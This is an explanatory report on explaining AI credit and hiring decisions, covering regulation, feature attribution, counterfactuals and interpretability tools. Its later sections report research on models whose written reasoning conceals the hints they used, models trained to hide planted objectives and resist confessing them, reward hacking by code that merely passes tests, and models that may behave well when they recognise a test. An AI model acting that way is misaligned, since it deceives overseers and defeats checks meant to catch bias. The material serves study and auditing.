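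The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, has issued two circulars on complex models. In the first, in May 2022, it confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, noted that this included models so opaque that the lender could not identify the reasons. In the second, the bureau said that lenders could not tick the closest match on its sample forms' checklist of common reasons if none was accurate (CFPB, 2023).

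The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the notice quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, but the bureau may not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them. The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, so the rule's duty to give specific reasons remains, with no exception for complicated models. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) adds that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents.

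In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the agency should disclose, among other things, the formula behind her score and the value it had given her on each factor. The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of such decisions.

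To satisfy that right, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the calculation, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A bank could therefore give a customer all of its model's weights without explaining anything in the legal sense. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

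The Austrian case also shows why an explanation has to be true as well as clear. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently produced the opposite result. The court said that if both results existed, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender cannot always avoid it by having an employee sign off, because the same court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for cases in which a person decides with the help of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. If the decision significantly harms someone, they can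 obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

This right has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It did not change the date for Article 86, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A bank might argue that no credit model is formally high-risk until those rules apply, so the right may be hard to use before December 2027.

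Borrowers have a newer right that does not depend on this classification. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, lets borrowers request a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment, including its logic, and a review of the decision when the lender uses automated processing to make the assessment. Member states had to apply their national versions of these rules from 20 November 2026, according to the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody.

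### Dividing an output into shares

Several techniques explain a model's output without requiring anyone to follow its inner workings. One of these, feature attribution, divides the output into shares and credits each to one input. The most widely used attributions are Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of joint work fairly among the people who did it. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

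The calculation starts from a baseline, which is a set of input values that stands for a typical or empty case. The software switches the inputs from their baseline values to the applicant's values, one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders. With n inputs, the formula is

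φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The order makes no difference on a scorecard, because the effects add up. On the scorecard with coefficients of 0.8 on missed payments and −0.02 on income in thousands of dollars, the baseline is no missed payments and an income of $50,000. For an applicant with two missed payments and an income of $20,000, missed payments account for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of the difference from the baseline and income accounts for −0.02 × (20 − 50) = 0.6, so missed payments are the main reason for a refusal. Under the commentary on Regulation B, lenders can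 already use a very similar method for scorecards, reporting the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average.

The order does matter in the toy network from earlier, f(x, z) = ReLU(x + z − 1) − ReLU(x − z). Suppose the applicant has x = 0.8 and z = 1, and the baseline is x = 0 and z = 0. The calculation needs four outputs:

- f(0, 0) = 0
- f(0.8, 0) = −0.8
- f(0, 1) = 0
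- f(0.8, 1) = 0.8

| Order of switching | Change from x | Change from z |
|---|---|---|
| x first, then z | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| z first, then x | +0.8 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0.8 |

The shares add up to 0.8, the whole difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's, and all of it goes to z. Yet raising x from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the output from 0.8 to 0.9, so an applicant who read x's zero share as "x made no difference" would be mistaken.

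The arithmetic is correct, but it averages a case in which x lowered the output with one in which x raised it by the same amount. The first case has z at 0, which is not the applicant's situation. The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is x = 0 and z = 1, switching z changes nothing, so x receives the full 0.8 and z receives zero. Lenders often average over many past customers instead of using one baseline, but they still have to choose which customers.

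### Fitting a simple model nearby

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few inputs, to the results. The simple model's coefficients serve as the explanation, rather like those of a scorecard built for one applicant.

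LIME's coefficients depend on how far the copies spread. Suppose every copy of the applicant with x = 0.8 and z = 1 stays within 0.1 of the original values. In that region the toy network's output is exactly x + z − 1, so LIME gives each input a coefficient of 1, which is correct for small changes. If the copies instead cover the four corners, where x and z are each 0 or 1, and all have equal weight, the best linear fit has a coefficient of 0 for x and 1 for z.

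| Method | x | z |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| LIME, copies within 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, copies at the four corners | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley values are shares of an output and the LIME figures are slopes, so their sizes are not comparable. But customers who received different rows would form quite different views of x.

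### Finding a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this method for automated decisions, partly because a firm can provide such an explanation without disclosing its model. The software searches for an input that crosses the decision threshold while staying as close as possible to the original. With a neural network, it can use the slope of the output to choose each change. If the software can only query the model, it can try changes and keep those that bring it closer to such an input.

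Suppose the lender with the two-input scorecard refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 5%. The applicant with two missed payments and an income of $20,000 has a probability of 14.2%. Any of these changes would have led to approval:

- no missed payments, with the same income
- one missed payment and an income of about $37,200
- two missed payments and an income of about $77,200

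All three statements are true, but the lender has to decide which is "closest", and there is no natural way to compare a missed payment with a thousand dollars. A useful counterfactual also has to be possible. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, but may be able to wait until it drops off the record. Finding the smallest change can take very long in the worst case, as the hardness results for networks with hidden layers showed, though a lender rarely needs the smallest one.

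The bank can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered application, which is an advantage over the other methods. Counterfactuals also come closest to what the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian case.

### What an attribution can fail to reveal

Financial supervisors know these methods have faults. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that international guidance for insurance supervisors suggests an insurer might use a complex system only if it also uses tools such as Shapley values or LIME, and recognises their limits. A commentary on their paper, CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, lists the main limits as instability, possible inaccuracy and the lack of a ground truth to check explanations against.

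LIME's instability comes largely from random sampling. As an extreme example, suppose the software fits the toy network with only three copies. If it draws (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the coefficient of x is 1. If it draws (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the coefficient is −1. Real software uses hundreds or thousands of copies, which makes such reversals less likely, but a model with many inputs needs more copies. A bank can test for this by repeating the explanation and checking whether the main reasons stay the same.

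An explanation is inaccurate, or "unfaithful" as researchers usually call it, when it does not match what the model does. LIME explains a simple substitute for the model, and the substitute may fit the model badly. The bank can measure the fit by checking how well the substitute predicts the model's outputs on new altered copies of the input. Shapley values have no such measure. They always add up to the right total, and they did so in the toy example even though they assigned x a value of zero.

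A harder problem is that there is no known correct explanation to check against. If LIME and Shapley values rank the reasons for an applicant's result differently, no measurement shows which ranking is right, because each method correctly measures something different. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often disagree and that practitioners tend to resolve the disagreements with rules of thumb. A firm can also manipulate such explanations to make an objectionable input appear harmless.

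Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attribution methods with two properties have an unavoidable limit. The first property is that the shares assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. The second is that the shares for a sum of models equal the sums of the shares for each model. Shapley values have both properties. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, someone who sees only such attributions may do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output.

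The toy network can illustrate the theorem. Compare it with two other networks:

f(x, z) = ReLU(x + z − 1) − ReLU(x − z)

g(x, z) = 0.8z

h(x, z) = 0.8z + x − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.4)

At x = 0.8 and z = 1, with a baseline of zero for both, f, g and h all output 0.8, with Shapley values of 0 for x and 0.8 for z. But if x rises to 0.9, f rises by 0.1, g stays the same and h falls by 0.1. A customer who knows only the Shapley values cannot tell whether a higher x would help, hurt or do nothing.

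The theorem, like the results on verification, covers the worst case. Shapley values are usually a fair guide to a credit model that has few interactions and in which each input always moves the output in the same direction. The theorem also applies only to people who have nothing but the attributions. A bank has the model, so it can raise x and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend that users first decide exactly what they want to know about the model, and often the best way to find out is to query it directly.

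### When the inputs are words

All of these methods can treat the tokens of a letter as inputs, but then they explain the output in terms of tokens. In the earlier example, a borrower writes "I have not missed a payment since March" and the bank asks whether the borrower has fallen behind. Suppose the output is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No", and that it is 0 without the words "not" and "missed", 3 with "missed" alone, 0 with "not" alone and −2 with both. The Shapley value of "missed" is the average of 3 and −2, or 0.5. The value of "not" is the average of 0 and −5, or −2.5.

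The explanation would therefore count "missed" as evidence that the borrower is behind and "not" as evidence against. Neither is much use to a customer, because the two words have to be read together to show that the borrower has missed no payments. The software can treat a phrase as a single input, but someone then has to choose the phrases, and different choices can change the share assigned to each input.

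It is also unclear what it means for a word to be absent. In a scorecard, the baseline for income is another income, but a word has no such obvious baseline. The software may delete the word or replace it with a neutral token, often producing a letter that no customer would write. Removing "not" makes a sentence claim the opposite, and removing most of the words leaves nonsense. The model's output for nonsense is a poor guide to how it treats real letters, yet a Shapley value gives these fragments much of the weight.

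The number of runs is another obstacle. An exact calculation needs one run for every combination of inputs that the software can switch to the applicant's values. A dozen inputs need 4,096 runs, but a letter of 300 tokens needs 2^300, so the software has to sample random orders of the tokens instead. Sampling 1,000 orders takes about 300,000 runs for one letter. Grouping the tokens into a dozen sentences reduces the exact calculation to 4,096 runs, but makes the explanation much coarser.

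The bank's own instructions to the model are tokens too. If the bank includes them when it calculates how much each token contributed to the output, they may account for much of the result, although the customer neither wrote them nor can change them. If the bank leaves them out, the explanation applies only when the model is given those same instructions.

The attribution also needs a single number to divide. That number is easy to find when the answer is "Yes" or "No". For a summary, the software might use the probability of the words the model wrote, which could show why the summary includes the word "late". A customer may care more about something the summary left out, but then the summary has no words for it whose probability the method could divide.

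Counterfactuals are easier to apply to text. A bank can rewrite the letter so that the borrower mentions two missed payments instead of three, keep everything else the same and run the model again. This is the matched-pair test applied to one customer, and it has the same weakness, because the rewriting may change more than that one fact. If the decision depends on random draws, the bank also has to run each version many times and compare the refusal rates. When the model would refuse the same letter six times in ten, any single refusal is partly due to chance, and facts about the applicant can't fully explain it.

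### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also write its own explanation, which is easy to produce and read, and refers to facts instead of tokens. The bank commonly either asks for reasons after the model has answered or has the model write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer because this helps with hard problems.

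A generative model produces a written reason for its answer the same way it produces any other text. Training rewards text that people would write or approve of, and lenders who refuse a loan usually write that the applicant's income was too low or debts too high. The model can write such a sentence whether or not income affected its answer. If the reason comes after the answer, the answer is already in the text, and the model only has to produce a reason that fits it.

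Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern.

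Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic repeated this kind of test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another presented the answer as information from unauthorised access to a system. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. They corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

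Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For the hint about unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity was not the cause.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to use the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training the model to solve difficult problems correctly made its chains of thought more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other.

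Other experiments have been more favourable. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a planted cue 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The evaluation organisation METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, used hints that a model could not exploit without working through several steps. The models' chains of thought then nearly always showed that they were using the hints. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, judged most leading reasoning models to be fairly easy, though not perfectly so, to monitor through their chains of thought, and easier when the models reasoned for longer.

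These findings are consistent with each other if a model has to write down reasoning that takes several steps, but can leave out influences that require no reasoning. This is a problem for lending because a model can react to a name, a formal tone or a neighbourhood without several steps of reasoning, so a chain of thought is most likely to omit these influences.

The newest evidence from lending supports this. Arcuschin and colleagues found biases in models' loan decisions, all of which the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned, so a rejected applicant could read an account of income and debts without learning what had made the difference. These results all come from particular models and tasks, so a bank that wants to rely on a newer model's reasons has to test that model with its own planted cues.

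### Which reasons a lender could defend

A footnote in the withdrawn *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed explanations that lenders compute after the decision. Such explanations only approximate the model, and the bureau said lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The bureau no longer follows the footnote, but the standard follows from the rule itself, since a reason has to describe a factor that actually affected the decision.

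A scorecard's points meet this standard without approximation, because they are the calculation that produced the decision. For a more complex credit model with named inputs, Shapley values can support a lawful reason if the lender checks them. The lender can set each of the main factors in turn to its baseline value, run the model again and see whether the score improves more than when other factors are changed in the same way. The lender should fix the baseline before looking at any applicant, because otherwise it could pick a baseline that produces the reasons it prefers. LIME explanations need the same check, and they must also agree across repeated runs.

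Checked counterfactuals are the best evidence because they are observations of the model, not estimates. They fit the European duty well. In the United States, the lender still has to identify the principal factors, which a single counterfactual may not show. In the scorecard example, raising the applicant's income from $20,000 to $50,000 cuts the predicted risk from 14.2% to 8.3%, still above the 5% limit. Income was a real reason for the refusal even though that increase would not have reversed the decision, so the lender should compare changes in the score as well as the outcome.

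When a language model makes the decision from a letter, token attributions and the model's own explanation can only suggest reasons, and both may be plausible but wrong. The bank can test a suggested reason by rewriting the letter. If the suggested reason is irregular income, and the refusal rate falls from 90% to 20% when the letter describes a regular salary, then irregular income did count against the applicant. If the rate stays at 90%, the bank has no evidence for that reason and should not put it in the refusal notice.

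A test of this kind can confirm a reason but cannot show that the list of reasons is complete. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If a model has a dozen named inputs, the lender can test every one. A letter has no fixed list of inputs, and the factor that mattered most might be a turn of phrase missing from both the model's explanation and the lender's. A lender could defend its reasons much more easily if it used the language model only to extract facts from the letter and used a scorecard to make the decision.

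## How much can interpretability tools read from a model's internals?

Rewriting a letter can confirm that irregular income counted against a borrower, but someone has to suspect irregular income first. A bank that holds a model's weights can look for possible factors inside the model. The bank can record the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a letter, and check whether they carry information about the borrower's income, health or origin. It can also change some activations partway through the calculation and see whether the output changes.

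Most interpretability tools only show that the activations contain some piece of information. A validator also has to find out whether the model uses it.

### Present or used

Suppose a letter produces the same two activations in models A and B. One, m, measures how far behind the borrower is with payments. The other, s, is 1 if the letter mentions illness and 0 if it does not. Model A computes a risk score of 2m, and model B computes 2m + s. A tool that reads s can detect a mention of illness perfectly in both models, but the mention raises the risk score only in model B.

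Comparing the scores of sick and healthy borrowers might not distinguish the models either. If sick borrowers have usually missed more payments, A also gives them higher scores on average. Setting s to 0 does distinguish the models, because B's score for a sick borrower falls by 1 and A's stays the same. Here a validator could read the two formulas instead, but in a large language model, dozens of layers can lie between an activation and the output. The practical way to find out how the activation affects the output is to change it and run the rest of the model again.

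The mortgage underwriting model that Tripathy and Buckmann tested treated Black and white names almost equally under an ordinary prompt but very differently under a prompt found by their search. The weights were the same both times, so the model could tell the names apart all along. A tool that looked only for information about race would probably have found it under both prompts.

An intervention can also mislead if it changes more than the validator intended. Suppose m averages 0.6 in letters that mention illness and 0.2 in the rest, so the two groups' averages differ by 0.4 in m and by 1 in s. If the validator subtracts this difference from model A's activations on a sick borrower's letter, A's score falls by 0.8, even though A ignores illness. If the validator instead computes the difference from pairs of letters that differ only in whether they mention illness, the difference in m is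 zero, so the subtraction doesn't change A's score.

A matched-pair test is also an intervention, but it changes the input instead of an activation. It already shows whether a mention of illness changes the output. Changing activations is worth the extra work when nobody can cleanly edit the attribute out of the text, or when the bank wants to remove the attribute's effect from every letter at once.

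### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, whose inputs are activations. To build one for illness, a validator collects letters that people have labelled as mentioning illness or not, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits the regression. The probe then estimates the probability that a new letter mentions illness.

Researchers keep probes simple because the activations come from the letter, and a powerful classifier could work out from them almost anything the letter states. If a weighted sum is enough to recover the attribute, the model itself has already done most of the computation needed to extract it.

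A probe is like a scorecard with hundreds or thousands of unnamed inputs. In the smallest GPT-2, each token's list has 768 numbers, and a weighted sum of that many inputs can generally fit any labels on 500 letters, even labels assigned by coin toss. Accuracy on the letters used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the probe works. The probe has to be accurate on other letters, preferably of a different kind, because a probe fitted to emails about illness may have picked up an apologetic tone instead. It should also be more accurate than a search for words such as "hospital".

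Information that is present in a model's activations but unused can be a warning. For example, if a probe finds information about an illness in the activations but the model's summary of a letter omits it, a loan officer can reread the letter.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the validator thought to label. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to list the contents of activations without labels, partly because superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts described earlier, seemed to make single units unreadable. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a list of activations h as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero:

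f = ReLU(Wh + b)

It then rebuilds the activations from the features:

h′ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each d is a direction, with one number for every activation. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions so that h′ stays close to h while few features are above zero. A person or a language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "illness".

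Autoencoders are usually judged by explained variance, which is 100% when they rebuild the activations perfectly. But an autoencoder can rebuild them well from the wrong features. Suppose some letters mention illness alone and others mention illness and lost income. One autoencoder might learn the features "illness" and "lost income", and another "illness alone" and "illness with lost income". Both can rebuild the activations for every letter, but training favours the second because it uses only one feature per letter. A validator who searched the second for a "lost income" feature would not find one.

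*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data with known true features. Three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers compare the tools on practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of messages absent from the detectors' training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than plain probes, which the team found to be very effective and to need little compute. The team then made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. A probe is therefore the better choice for an attribute that a bank can name and label, though an autoencoder may still help find attributes that nobody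 thought to label.

Some researchers now doubt that the second network is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can understand most individual units in models with up to trillions of weights. In an older image model, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary design improvements raised the share to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

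In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single units in open language models are useful. The units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Readable units would save a validator a lot of work, but the network built from a logic puzzle showed that they wouldn't be enough to tell how the model responds to an input.

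### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces some of the steps between a prompt and one output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The researchers started with a replacement model, a copy in which 30 million features take the place of the hidden units in the feed-forward layers. For a single prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They then dropped the minor contributions and grouped the remaining features by meaning. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method in detail.

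When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". Another path led from the Dallas features to "Austin" without passing through the Texas features.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the original model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

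Some checks of this kind cannot fail, because the researchers' method fixes the values of some earlier layers during an intervention, which guarantees that certain effects match the graph. The researchers therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answer, which could have contradicted the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs contain "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. They also copy the attention proportions from the original model without explaining them. If a borrower's name affected a summary by changing which sentences the model drew on, the graph might not show why.

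The error nodes and attention proportions differ between prompts, so each graph applies to only one prompt. To learn how the model treats missed payments in general, a validator would need graphs for many letters, and most of those graphs might be uninformative. A feature missing from a graph would also prove little. In a study of how the model writes rhyming poems, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

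### Editing activations in hiring decisions

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. A common method subtracts the average activations for one set of texts from those for another to get a direction, then adds a multiple of that direction to the activations for a new text. A sensible control is to add a random direction of the same size. If that changes the output just as much, the steering has probably only disrupted the model.

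Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a related method to reduce race and gender bias in hiring decisions. They first tested models on matched pairs of real IT CVs, using names to signal race and gender, with four different instructions not to discriminate. In a bare setting, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of at most about 2 percentage points. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and published culture statement, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

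Three commercial models given the same company details developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

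To find a direction for race in each open model, the researchers used synthetic scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. They subtracted the average activations for one racial group from those for the other and rescaled the result. They found a direction for gender in the same way. For a single direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the list of activations, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u measures how far v extends along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8), b is 2 and a candidate's activations are (4, 3). Then v·u is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, which is 2.8 above the midpoint. Subtracting 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (2.32, 0.76), which extends exactly 2 along u.

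The researchers made this edit at every token and layer. The edit moves every candidate to the midpoint, so an employer or lender can apply it without knowing anyone's race.

The edit typically reduced the gaps to below 1 point and always kept them below 2.5. It also worked on CVs without names, where the only hint of race was a college affiliation, such as Morehouse, a historically Black college, instead of Emory. The researchers had not used colleges to find the direction, so the direction seems to represent race more generally and not just a list of names.

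An edit could also close a gap by damaging the model until it treated everyone alike, so the researchers tested the edited models on a standard test of general knowledge to rule this out. Scores fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma 3. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. The researchers had earlier tried setting the value along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, but this left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

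The gaps shrank when the researchers changed only the models' information about race and gender, which is strong evidence that the models used it in their decisions. It is weaker evidence that a bank could rely on one edit everywhere. Karvonen and Marks studied hiring, with two racial groups and two genders. They cite Nguyen and Tan (2025), who reduced bias by about half in two smaller models by erasing representations of race, but found that the edit carried over poorly to prompts with a different template. A lender would have to repeat its matched-pair tests with the edit in place, using its own prompt and letters.

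### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one for each of several Claude models, using two additional copies of that model. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

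The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that had produced the activations, which gave an explained variance of 30–40%. Further training raised this to 60–80% and made the descriptions more informative. But the training rewards rebuilding the activations accurately and does not require the descriptions to be true.

Some descriptions are false. The tool might name a king who never appears in a passage about a historical dynasty. The researchers found that false details usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. If a description of a borrower's letter mentioned a divorce, a validator could treat it as a hint of family trouble and check the letter.

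The tool helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The tool's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

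The descriptions can also reveal traits that a user has not stated but the context implies, such as gender or occupation. A lender could use them to check whether a model had inferred a borrower's origin from a letter with no name on it, though this would show only that the information is present, not that it affected the model's output.

To test whether a model uses the information, a researcher can edit the description, convert both the original and edited versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's activations. In one example, the descriptions indicated that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and steered the model with the difference, which had the intended effect about half the time. When such an edit fails, the model may not use the information, or the rebuilt activations may be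 too inaccurate to affect it.

The descriptions may also help validators check matched-pair tests, where a model could behave well because it recognises the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the team made the tests more realistic. A bank with white-box access could compare descriptions of its test letters with descriptions of real letters before trusting the results.

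Another method reads activations as single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that a listed word does not have to appear in the output. The method measures how much a small change in one activation alters the model's later numbers, and averages this effect over many positions in text.

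An average of slopes can hide what happens in particular cases. In the toy network, for example, the opposite slopes for x would cancel out. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy slopes at some positions spoil the average used by the Jacobian lens. Their version sorts the activations into groups, calculates the slopes for each group separately and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

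### Audits of models with planted behaviour

To test whether these tools help an investigator, researchers can plant a behaviour in a model, train the model not to admit it, and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* with a model that exploited flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth team, which had neither, did not. But a simple search of the training data by meaning also worked well, so it is unclear from this audit how much access to the weights helped.

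Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison with an AI investigator in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models to hide it in two ways, which made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model in each set-up, which made 896 audits per set-up.

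| Investigator's extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Continuing many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Completing answers from many forced openings | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a helper model writes a range of inputs and the investigator reads the audited model's outputs. None of the three uses activations. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, these tools did no better than chat.

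Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

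White-box tools made a large difference to some audits. In one version of a model that was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, the investigator found the scepticism once in 16 attempts by chat alone, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with activation oracles. But with two of the three best black-box tools, the investigator found it 15 times.

The investigator also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

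A more capable investigator might learn more from the same tools. But behaviours that researchers plant with narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that develop in ordinary training, so the white-box tools may work less well on a bank's model than they did here.

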